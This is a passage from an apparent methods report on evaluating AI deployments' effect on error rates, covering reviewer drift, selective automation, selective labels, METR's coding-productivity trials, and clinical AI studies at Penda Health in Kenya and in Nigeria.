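The office should have at least two reviewers score the same random sample of claims each month, and keep at least one reviewer throughout the deployment. Suppose Ruth and Sam both score 500 claims. Ruth alone marks 12 as wrong, Sam alone marks 2, and they agree on the rest. The difference in severity is (12 − 2) / 500 = 2.0 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. The correction for the change in their shares of the work is then 1.1 points, plus or minus 0.8. With 2,000 shared claims and the same rates of disagreement, the correction's margin would be about 0.4 points.

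To detect drift that all the reviewers share, the office needs an anchor set, a fixed set of claims with agreed answers that reviewers score again every period. It should contain many wrong claims, because the detection rate is measured on those. With 100 wrong claims, the margin of error on a fall in detection from 41% to 30% would be about 13 points if the two sets of scores were independent. With 300, it would be about 8. The office should mix the anchor claims into ordinary work without marking them, and give each reviewer a different part of the set each time so that they are less likely to remember the answers.

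AI judges should score the anchor set whenever their version changes. In Sunkavalli's tests, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest, of 19 points, needed about 100. The office should save the old version's scores because it may lose access to that version, as Sunkavalli did with one judge during the study.

Telling reviewers the right answers to some known cases can improve their detection rate, but it also changes their standards. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 users of a medical labelling app. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were, but they also raised more false alarms. An office that uses such feedback should start well before the deployment and keep the mix of feedback cases the same afterwards.

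Reviewers should not know whether a claim comes from before or after the deployment, or whether the model helped with it. They should also record their own judgment before they see the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels text by characteristics of the speaker, shows annotators the model's answers only after they have given their own. Reviewers may still recognise the model's style after names and labels are removed, so the office can ask them to guess which letters the model drafted and check whether they do better than chance.

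For the main comparison, the office should shuffle claims from months 12 and 18 into the same batches and have the same reviewers score them over the same weeks. Fatigue or a general shift in standards then affects both months' claims about equally. With 3,000 claims from each month and error rates near 4.1% and 3.0%, the difference would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points.

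## When the model handles only some of the cases

Even if reviewers judge every claim by the same standard, a comparison can mislead when the model and the staff handle different kinds of claims. Suppose the claims office's 10,000 monthly claims consist of 7,000 easy ones, such as lost phones, and 3,000 hard ones, such as disputed injuries. The office lets the model decide the easy claims by itself. Handlers then have more time for the hard ones and do slightly better on them. If reviewers catch every error, the figures might be:

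| | Claims | Errors before, all by hand | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7,000 | 140 (2%) | 70 (1%), by the model |
| Hard | 3,000 | 270 (9%) | 240 (8%), by handlers |
| All | 10,000 | 410 (4.1%) | 310 (3.1%) |

The deployment lowered the office's error rate by 1 point, but the handlers' error rate rose from 4.1% to 8% because they no longer do any easy claims. On those claims, the error rate fell from 2% to 1%. Comparing the model's 1% with the handlers' 8% would overstate this gain as seven points.

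A model that raises the office's error rate can look just as impressive. If the model got 3% of the easy claims wrong and handlers still got 9% of the hard ones wrong, the office's error rate would rise to 4.8%, but the model's rate would be six points below the handlers'.

Selective automation is the use of a model on only some cases, or by only some people, for reasons linked to how likely errors are. It can result from an office's rule for routing cases, from staff choosing whether to use the tool, from handlers accepting some drafts and rejecting others, or from reviewers checking only part of the finished work.

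### Staff who choose to use the tool

Studies of AI scribes show how much results depend on who uses a tool. Most measure time rather than errors, but selection affects both measures in the same way. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, physicians at Stanford Health Care decided at each visit whether to use a scribe. The comparison group combined the visits of physicians who never adopted the scribe with visits where adopters chose to write the note themselves. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the scribe, the physicians or the patients.

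Analysing only frequent users adds to the problem. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports time savings from electronic records for high users only, who were 45 of the 79 clinicians in the pilot. The review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a similar study of 19 clinicians who used a scribe in more than 60% of visits. Their documentation time per visit was 28.8% lower than before. The same review describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, while non-users' time fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. The difference-in-differences is

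(4.8 − 5.3) − (4.7 − 5.0) = −0.2 minutes

so more than half of the users' improvement also occurred among physicians without the scribe.

Heavier use often goes with larger gains. Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, describes a study of more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes and 6,770 without. Those who used the scribe in more than half of their visits had three times the reduction in documentation time, but they were only 32% of users. Heavier use may itself save more time, or clinicians whose visits suit the scribe may use it more. If the second explanation is right, making everyone use it in most visits would not triple the savings.

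The review *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' customer-support study, novices resolved 30% more issues per hour with the assistant, twice the average gain. If mostly novices take up a voluntary tool, the average gain among users overstates what their colleagues would get. Comparing users' error rates with non-users' could instead understate the tool's benefit, because novices probably make more mistakes without it.

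### Drafts that handlers accept

Suppose the model drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 80 of them wrong. Handlers accept 800 drafts, including 24 wrong ones, and reject the other 200. The error rate among accepted drafts is 3%, which looks better than the 4.1% the office had by hand. But handlers still have to decide the 200 claims whose drafts they rejected. If those claims are harder than average and handlers get 9% of them wrong, the error rate for all 1,000 is

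(24 + 18) / 1,000 = 4.2%

so the model has not reduced errors at all. A vendor could truthfully report the 3%, because handlers removed most of the model's mistakes before anyone calculated the rate.

The share of text that people keep is no better a measure of accuracy. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a scribe pilot in which clinicians kept 78% of the AI-written text on average, but individuals kept from 20% to 93%. A clinician who keeps 93% may be getting good drafts or may not be reading them closely.

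### Cases that nobody checks

An organisation can also misjudge a model because it learns the true outcome of only some decisions. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, give the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether that defendant would have returned for trial. The observed outcomes therefore come only from defendants whom judges considered safe enough to release. Similarly, a claims office may not discover that it wrongly refused a claim unless the customer appeals.

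The most basic mistake is to count unchecked work as correct. Suppose the office audits a random 700 of the model's 7,000 claims and finds 7 errors. Dividing 7 by all 7,000 claims gives an error rate of 0.1%, but only 700 were checked, so the estimated rate is 1%.

If the office checks some kinds of claims more often than others, it has to weight the results. Suppose it checks 900 of 9,000 small claims and finds 18 errors, and checks 500 of 1,000 large claims and finds 50. The raw rate is 68 / 1,400 = 4.9%. Each checked small claim represents 10 claims and each checked large claim represents 2, so the estimate for all claims is

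(18 × 10 + 50 × 2) / 10,000 = 2.8%

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that allow an exact estimate of this kind. Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone checks a case must not depend on its true outcome. Every kind of case must also have some chance of being checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because experts decide some kinds of cases the same way every time. If handlers refuse every claim that lacks a receipt and never review those refusals, no weighting can show how many were wrong.

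A randomised comparison can partly solve this problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) uses a loan example to explain a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues. In the example, loan officers without AI approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 repay while 60 default. Officers with AI advice approve 650 of another 1,000, and 590 repay while 60 default. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. But if the lender assigned applicants to the two groups at random, both groups contain the same number of good borrowers on average. The officers with AI approved 50 more of them, so they must have wrongly refused 50 fewer. The calculation assumes that AI advice doesn't change whether an approved borrower repays.

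The lender can't use this method to evaluate an AI system that would decide alone, because the system would approve some people whom the officers refused. Suppose there are 100 such people among 1,000 applicants. If all 100 would default, the AI system makes 100 more mistakes than the officers on this group. If all would repay, it makes 100 fewer. Without further assumptions, the difference in error rates is therefore uncertain by 20 percentage points. In general, the width of the range is

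(1 + ℓ) × (the share of applicants whom officers refuse and the AI would approve)

where ℓ is the cost of refusing a good borrower divided by the cost of approving a bad one. In this example ℓ is 1 and the share is 0.10.

Lakkaraju and colleagues narrow the gap with a method called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers. The analyst starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because the court can observe those defendants' outcomes. The analyst then removes the defendants the algorithm ranks as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and checks whether more or fewer of those remaining fail to return than under the stricter judge. The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar cases. D’Amour writes that Ben-Michael and colleagues get tighter limits by combining outcomes from both groups in a randomised trial instead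 of relying on the most lenient decision-maker.

### METR's second trial of AI coding tools

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into selection in a randomised trial. In early 2025, it found that AI tools made 16 experienced open-source developers slower. It started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, give these results, based on more than 800 tasks in the second trial:

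| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the estimates probably understate the speedup. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more likely to decline.

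Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on seven tasks out of ten and 50% on the other three, and all ten take equally long by hand. The average saving is

0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 50 = 18.5%

If developers withhold the three tasks with the large savings, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. That is correct for the tasks they submitted, but not for their work as a whole. Randomisation can't fix this, because the developers chose which tasks to submit before METR randomised them.

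Some developers also did not finish some of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest ones, leaving them out makes work without AI look faster than it was. METR considered this problem less severe than the withheld tasks. It also had trouble measuring time when developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

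METR's case that the estimates are too low depends on developers knowing where AI helps them most. METR (2026) notes in a report on a later survey that developers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. AI may therefore have saved less time on some of the withheld tasks than the developers expected. The trial is weak evidence about the size of the speedup, and METR treats it as such.

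Looking only at tasks where people used AI introduces the opposite bias. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long the work in 5,305 transcripts from the coding agent Claude Code would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings for seven METR staff ranged from 1.5x to 13x. These figures leave out tasks the staff didn't use the agent for, where the savings would probably have been smaller.

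The cases the model handles may also include work that nobody would have done without AI. A note on task substitution by METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day. AI halves the time for a code change, so the same work now takes six hours, a productivity gain of 33%. The engineer then uses the two spare hours to write four more code changes. All of this work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which makes the gain 50%. Both figures are correct, but they describe different mixes of tasks.

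METR measured time. The same selection could distort an error rate in either direction, because people withhold tasks to avoid tedious work, and the model may save a lot of effort on a task without preventing many errors. Suppose the claims office runs a similar trial, and its handlers withhold the fifth of claims that have very long files. On the other claims, the model lowers the error rate by 1 point. If it lowers the rate on long files by 4 points, the true average effect is

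0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−4) = −1.6 points

If handlers stop reading long files carefully and the error rate on those files rises by 2 points, the true average change is only −0.4 points. The trial would show −1.0 points with or without that rise. Unfinished work would also bias the result. If handlers without the model set aside their hardest claims, the office would never record the errors they would have made on those claims, and the model would look less useful than it is.

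METR has considered several other designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but more people might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise.

Another option is to give everybody the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for training an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants could not choose an easier task, and nobody had to work without AI. But the result compares two models on one task, so it does not show how much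 either helps compared with no AI.

### From the effect of access to the effect of use

Dividing the effect of access by the rate of use gives the effect where staff use the model, but the assumption behind that division can easily fail. Suppose the claims office gives a random half of its handlers access, and their error rate is 0.5 points lower than the others'. They use the model on 40% of their claims. If u is the share of claims on which they use it, then

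effect of access = u × (effect where they use it) + (1 − u) × (effect on their other claims)

If access has no effect on the other claims, the last term is zero and

effect where they use it = −0.5 / 0.40 = −1.25 points

The interval widens by the same factor, from −0.9 to −0.1 points for the effect of access to −2.25 to −0.25 points for the effect of use. The estimate applies only to the kinds of claims on which handlers chose to use the model, so requiring them to use it on every claim might not lower the office's error rate by 1.25 points.

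The share u should be calculated only from cases where staff had access to the tool. In the UW Health trial, clinicians used the scribe for 38% of 71,487 notes, according to Consultant360, a medical news site. But the clinicians started in three waves, so on average they had access for only three quarters of the trial. If the waves were equal in size and wrote notes at a steady pace, clinicians used the scribe for about 0.38 / 0.75 = 51% of the notes they wrote while they had access. Dividing by 38% instead of 51% would overstate the effect of using the scribe by about a third. If the comparison group also uses the tool, the analyst should divide by the difference between the two groups' rates of use.

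*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) offers a real case for the calculation, again with time as the outcome. The trial randomly gave 238 physicians one of two scribes or neither. Physicians used the scribe Nabla in 29.5% of visits, and access to it reduced their time writing notes by 9.5%, with an interval of 1.8% to 17.2%. If visits with and without the scribe would otherwise have taken equally long to write up, the reduction where they used it was

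9.5 / 0.295 = 32%

with an interval of about 6% to 58%. For the other scribe, DAX Copilot, the same calculation gives a reduction of 5%, but the interval runs from a 28% reduction to an 18% increase.

These results depend heavily on access having no other effect. If handlers at the claims office learn from the model and make 0.3 points fewer errors on the claims they do by hand, the effect where they use it is

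(−0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3) / 0.40 = −0.8 points

instead of −1.25. If they become careless and do 0.2 points worse by hand, it is −1.55. The routing example breaks the assumption too. The model handled 70% of claims and the overall rate fell by 1 point, so the division gives −1.43 points. The true effect on the easy claims was −1.0, and the calculation wrongly credits the model's own decisions with the handlers' improvement on hard claims.

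Access to a model can also make people worse at cases where it gives no answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians who worked with a model that withheld some of its predictions. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians missed more problems (false negatives). The harm was greatest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before. The clinicians judged written cases in an online survey, so the effect in a hospital could differ.

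The office can test the assumption on claims identified at intake as ones the model cannot process, such as those with handwritten files. If the assumption holds, handlers with and without access should have the same error rate on these claims. A difference would show that access affects work the model cannot do. Claims on which handlers chose not to use the model are unsuitable for this test because they may be unusually hard or simple.

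The test needs a lot of data. With 3,000 such claims in each group and an error rate of about 9%, the difference has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, even if the claims are independent. The test could easily miss a 1-point improvement like the one in the routing example. Passing the test also doesn't prove that access has no effect on claims where handlers could have used the model but did not.

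### Eligibility lists, holdouts and routing logs

The main safeguard is to decide whether each claim is eligible for the model when it arrives, and to count every eligible claim in the results. As in an intention-to-treat analysis, a claim stays in its original group even if the model returns it to a person, a handler rejects the draft or nobody finishes it on time. This prevents the office from improving the model's figures by moving difficult claims elsewhere.

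It also needs a holdout, a randomly chosen share of eligible claims that people handle without the model. Suppose the office holds out 10% of its easy claims, or 700 a month. People get 2% of these wrong, and the model gets 1% of the other 6,300 wrong. The difference of 1 percentage point has a margin of error of about 1.1 points after one month and 0.4 after six, if the claims are independent. The holdout leads to about seven extra errors a month. The office can also run the model on the holdout in shadow mode, as Penda did for half its clinicians, to see where the model's decisions would have differed from people's.

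A holdout of easy claims measures the model's effect only on easy claims. It misses the handlers' improvement on hard ones, because every handler has the time the model frees up. To measure the whole effect of deployment, the office needs to keep some teams without the model. Those teams also give a better comparison if handlers who rarely see easy claims get out of practice, since that would raise the error rate in the holdout and make the model look better than it is.

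The office should log the routing rule, every change to it and the reason for each exception. In the scribe pilot where clinicians kept 78% of the AI text, individual clinicians used the tool in 30% to 89% of visits. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* reports that neither the institution nor the vendor recorded why clinicians left the tool off. Without those reasons, nobody can tell whether clinicians avoided it for difficult patients.

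A change in the routing rule can look like an improvement in the model. Suppose the model at first handles all 7,000 easy claims, with a 1% error rate, and 1,000 of the hard ones, with an 8% error rate. Its overall error rate is 150 / 8,000 = 1.9%. The office then sends those hard claims back to handlers, who also get 8% of them wrong. The model's error rate falls to 1.0%, but the office still makes 310 errors in total. If the log includes the difficulty score used to route claims, the analyst can also compare claims just above and just below the cut-off. Those claims are nearly alike except for who handled them, but the result may not hold for much easier or harder ones.

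If the mix of incoming claims changes, the analyst can reweight the results to the original mix. Suppose 8,000 easy and 2,000 hard claims arrive in month 18, with error rates of 1% and 8%. The overall rate is 2.4%, but with the original mix it would have been

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1%

so 0.7 points of the fall from 4.1% came from easier claims. The measure of difficulty must come from information available before routing, such as the type of claim and the length of the file. The time a handler spends on a claim won't do, because the model can change it. Reweighting also can't compare the model with people if the model takes every easy claim, because there are then no easy claims in the handlers' queue to give more weight to. The holdout keeps some there.

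## Three clinical deployments: errors in the record, errors seen in person and patient outcomes

Even with a fair comparison group, the result depends on which errors a study measures. A process error is a mistake in how staff did the work, such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic, whether or not it harmed anyone. An outcome is what happened to the patient afterwards. Two studies in Kenya and one in Nigeria tested AI advice for clinic staff using reviews of the notes, a physician's assessment of the same patients, laboratory tests and later phone calls to patients. The AI appeared most helpful when reviewers judged it from the notes.

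### The Penda Health rollout

Penda Health ran its AI Consult tool in 15 of its Nairobi clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. A random half of the clinicians in each clinic saw the tool's alerts. Most primary care in Kenya comes from clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree.

Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579. The larger total probably comes from two swapped digits, because OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) lists 20,859 visits in the group with alerts, while the paper lists 20,589.

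To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about AI. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The results from March onwards, after Penda began coaching its staff, were:

| Part of the visit | Error rate without alerts | Error rate with alerts | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Reduction in the first month (95% interval) |
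|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) |

The error rates in the table follow from the relative reductions and the number needed to treat, which is how many visits with the tool it takes to avoid one error. For treatment that number is 13.9, so the absolute reduction is 1 / 13.9 = 7.2 percentage points, and the rate without alerts is

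7.2 / 0.127 = 57%

The rates are high partly because the threshold for an error was low. An antibiotic broader than necessary was enough for a treatment score of 2.

After adjustment for clustering, clinics and patients, diagnosis errors were 16.8% lower (6.9% to 25.6%) and treatment errors were 12.2% lower (5.1% to 18.8%). Because the study randomized clinicians within each clinic, this is strong evidence that the deployment reduced the errors physicians found in the notes.

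The evidence that coaching made the tool more effective is weaker. If the ratings from the two periods are independent, the published intervals imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the change in the tool's effect on treatment errors and about 0.18 for the change in its effect on diagnostic errors. The reduction in investigation errors was slightly smaller after coaching began. Penda coached only the clinicians with the tool, so the later results measure the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

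### Shadow mode

Because Penda ran AI Consult in shadow mode for the clinicians without access, Korom and colleagues could count the hidden alerts.

Physicians found diagnosis errors in 46.2% of visits where the tool's last check of the diagnosis was red, 35.3% where it was yellow and 20.5% where it was green. For investigations, the error rates were 29.4%, 32.5% and 30.7%, so the colours were uninformative. A clinic can compare alerts with physicians' ratings in shadow mode, before it shows any alerts to staff, and switch off the kinds that don't correspond to errors.

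Shadow mode alone can't measure the effect of deployment, because nobody reacts to hidden output. Once some staff can see the alerts, alert counts are also a poor substitute for error counts. Clinicians with access could edit a note until the alert cleared, so part of the fall in unresolved red alerts may come from edits that cleared the alert without fixing an error.

Comparing only the visits with red alerts is also risky. In those visits, clinicians with access made 31.5% fewer diagnosis errors, about twice the overall reduction. But they had learned to avoid some alerts, so their visits that still had one may have differed from those in the other group.

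Hiding alerts also raises an ethical problem. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, five of them about patients of clinicians without access. In three of those five cases, the tool had logged red alerts that might have prevented the lapse if someone had seen them. One of those three patients, a young adult with chest pain, died. The other seven reports came from the group with access, and one was about an infant who died after red alerts. The clinician may not have seen them because alerts were not yet displaying reliably. Twelve reports are too few to compare the groups' safety.

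### How far to trust the ratings

The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Two of them rated the same visit in 1,387 cases, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. For treatment errors, they agreed about 61% of the time, when chance alone would give about 50%. Random disagreement makes a real difference between the groups look smaller but doesn't create one. Differences in how strictly the physicians rated are also unlikely to explain the result, because they didn't know which group a note came from.

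Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, also rated the notes. Their ratings showed treatment errors falling by 21.5% and 19.1% respectively, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings, and history errors falling by about 46%, compared with 31.8%. Korom and colleagues raise the possibility that if clinicians edited their notes to satisfy AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, a related model might rate those edits more highly than a physician would.

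They also point out that the models agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another. This agreement was measured across all the notes, so the models could still have been biased towards the edited ones. The models may also have found larger effects because their ratings were less random. The data can't separate these explanations, so the physicians' smaller estimates are safer to use.

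A more basic limitation is that the physicians and the models saw only what the clinicians wrote. Suppose 30 of 100 notes don't mention an examination that the diagnosis depends on, but in 20 of those visits the clinician did the examination without recording it. If the tool gets all 30 clinicians to do the examination and record it, the physicians and models will count 30 fewer errors, although only 10 patients received better care. They can also miss real errors. If a clinician never asks about a symptom, the note may look complete and the diagnosis reasonable.

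The faults physicians marked at Penda suggest both documentation and care improved. With the tool, the share of notes with no record of a relevant examination fell from 45.2% to 34.3%, and the share missing key details of the history fell from 69.1% to 58.9%. The share with a main diagnosis that was probably wrong fell less, from 26.5% to 23.2%. Physicians found a missing additional diagnosis about equally often in both groups. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end compared with 490, and spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit compared with 13.0.

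The rollout provides little information about patients' health. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, and about 39% responded. Among respondents, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance. The share who went to another pharmacy or clinic was also similar in both groups, but this share is a doubtful measure of quality. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

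OpenAI paid for the study, recruited the physicians, took part in the analysis and reporting, and advised Penda on developing the tool further. Seven of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. Blinding the physicians limited how much these interests could affect the ratings. The analysis code is public, but the patient data are not, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

### A randomised trial in the same clinics

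A second study at Penda had a different funder, the Gates Foundation, and followed up nearly all its patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, gave AI Consult to 52 of 103 clinical officers, chosen at random, and included 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

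The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a life-threatening event. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two Kenyan family physicians reviewed each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had the tool.

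Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear benefit, but a halving of treatment failures is unlikely.

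The notes did improve. The expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for completeness. The intervals for all three increases were well above zero. These results, which came from Kenyan reviewers and without OpenAI's involvement, support the main finding of the rollout. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the better notes didn't require much extra time.

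Measures of specific diagnoses and treatments did not show a similar improvement. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the group with the tool received correct antibiotic treatment, compared with 46% in the other group. For some patients, the correct treatment was no antibiotics. Clinical officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% for those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the fever comparison included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, but the researchers chose that analysis after the trial.

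Clinical officers also made limited use of the advice. The panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Unlike the rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. It measured the effect of making AI Consult available in ordinary conditions, and more active coaching might have produced a larger effect.

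### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Without adjustment, the odds ratio is

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

so the raw figures suggest slightly more failures with the tool. The likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups saw patients at different clinics. The rollout balanced the groups within each clinic, but the trial drew officers in blocks of four, six or eight, and its article doesn't describe any balancing by clinic. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

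In eight of the 16 clinics, more patients saw officers with the tool than without it. Those clinics had 70% of the patients whose officers used the tool, but only 32% of the other patients. If treatment fails more often at those eight clinics for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

The table uses the real numbers of patients and the real totals, but the split of failures between the two sets of clinics is invented:

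| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Eight clinics with more patients in the tool group | 52 of 1,511 (3.4%) | 87 of 3,291 (2.6%) |
| The other eight clinics | 42 of 3,143 (1.3%) | 15 of 1,402 (1.1%) |
| All clinics | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) |

In this example, the tool lowers the odds of failure by 20% to 24% in both sets of clinics, yet the overall failure rate is higher with the tool, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues do not give this explanation, which is inferred from the patient numbers. Differences between individual officers could also contribute. An officer with the tool who had many patients and many failures would affect the raw rate more than the adjusted estimate.

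The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for where patients were treated, but it is still uncertain. The estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this agreement adds less support than it seems to because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them. With about 12 failures per clinic, most of the estimates would lean in the same direction as the average.

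### Carry-over from the rollout

The trial began four days after the rollout ended. PATH (2025), the health organisation that sponsored the trial, had announced it on 11 March, while half of Penda's clinicians were using the tool. If the trial randomly assigned clinicians without regard to their group in the rollout, about half of its control group had probably just used AI Consult for up to 11 weeks. The trial's article doesn't describe a waiting period to let the effects of earlier use fade, or any adjustment for them.

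This matters because clinicians in the rollout seem to have learned from the alerts. Suppose the tool prevents 20% of treatment failures, and half of that benefit comes from habits that last after clinicians lose access. Half of the control group would then already have 10% fewer failures, which lowers the control group's average by 5%. The trial would measure a reduction of

1 − 0.80 / 0.95 = 16%

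instead of 20%. Sharing advice within a clinic would hide more of the benefit. In the rollout's staff survey, one clinician described a "ripple effect" on the notes of colleagues without the tool.

Even in the rollout, the comparison group may have had some experience of AI advice. From February 2024, Penda's clinicians could ask an earlier version of the tool for feedback, and they did so in about 60% of visits. Neither study therefore measures the full effect of introducing AI advice to clinicians who have never had it. But the notes of the trial's two groups still differed clearly, so carry-over can't have removed the whole difference between them.

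### Two plans for the same patient in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared care plans with and without AI advice for the same patient. Community health workers with a three-year diploma saw patients at two private clinics in Kano. Each worker wrote a plan, received feedback on it from a language model and could then revise it. The model was OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the study's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025).

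A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated the health worker's two plans without being told which one the worker had made with the AI's help. The AI's advice never affected a patient's care, so the study can't measure health outcomes. It also had no group of workers who revised their plans without AI feedback, so some of the changes may have come from the workers taking a second look.

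The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. In the first weeks, physicians always saw the plan made without AI first because of a software fault, so the analysis of their ratings includes only visits after the team fixed the fault.

Health workers liked the feedback and often acted on it. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the recorded diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the AI had helped them provide better care.

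The physicians who had seen the patients found little improvement. They judged that 64.2% of the original plans contained an error. The share was 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, with an interval from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher. The share of plans with missing medicines fell by 2.5 points and the share with missing care instructions by 2.2 points, but the share with a missing diagnosis did not change. The revised plans also included slightly more tests that the physicians considered useless.

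Excluding those who were unsure, physicians correctly guessed whether a plan had involved the AI 58% of the time. They tended to rate a plan more favourably if they thought it had, but adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. Researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including patients whose physician had not ordered them. They then checked whether each plan had ordered the right tests:

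| Condition | Patients with the condition | Found by tests in the original plan | Found by tests in the revised plan | Change in unnecessary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | −3.8 points |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | +3.7 points |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | +5.1 points |

An unnecessary test here means one for a patient who had no relevant symptoms or tested negative. Some negative tests are part of good care, but the AI mostly added tests for the wrong patients. The AI did not cause the missed case of malaria, because its feedback was to confirm malaria with a test before treating it, and the health worker removed the test but kept the medicine. The share of plans with the wrong treatment for one of the three conditions fell by 0.4 percentage points from 7.4%, which could be due to chance.

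These tests are the most objective evidence in the study, but they cover only three conditions and few positive cases. They make it unlikely that the AI found most of the missed cases of anaemia. They can't rule out a smaller improvement or an improvement for other illnesses.

### Readers and treating physicians judge the same plans

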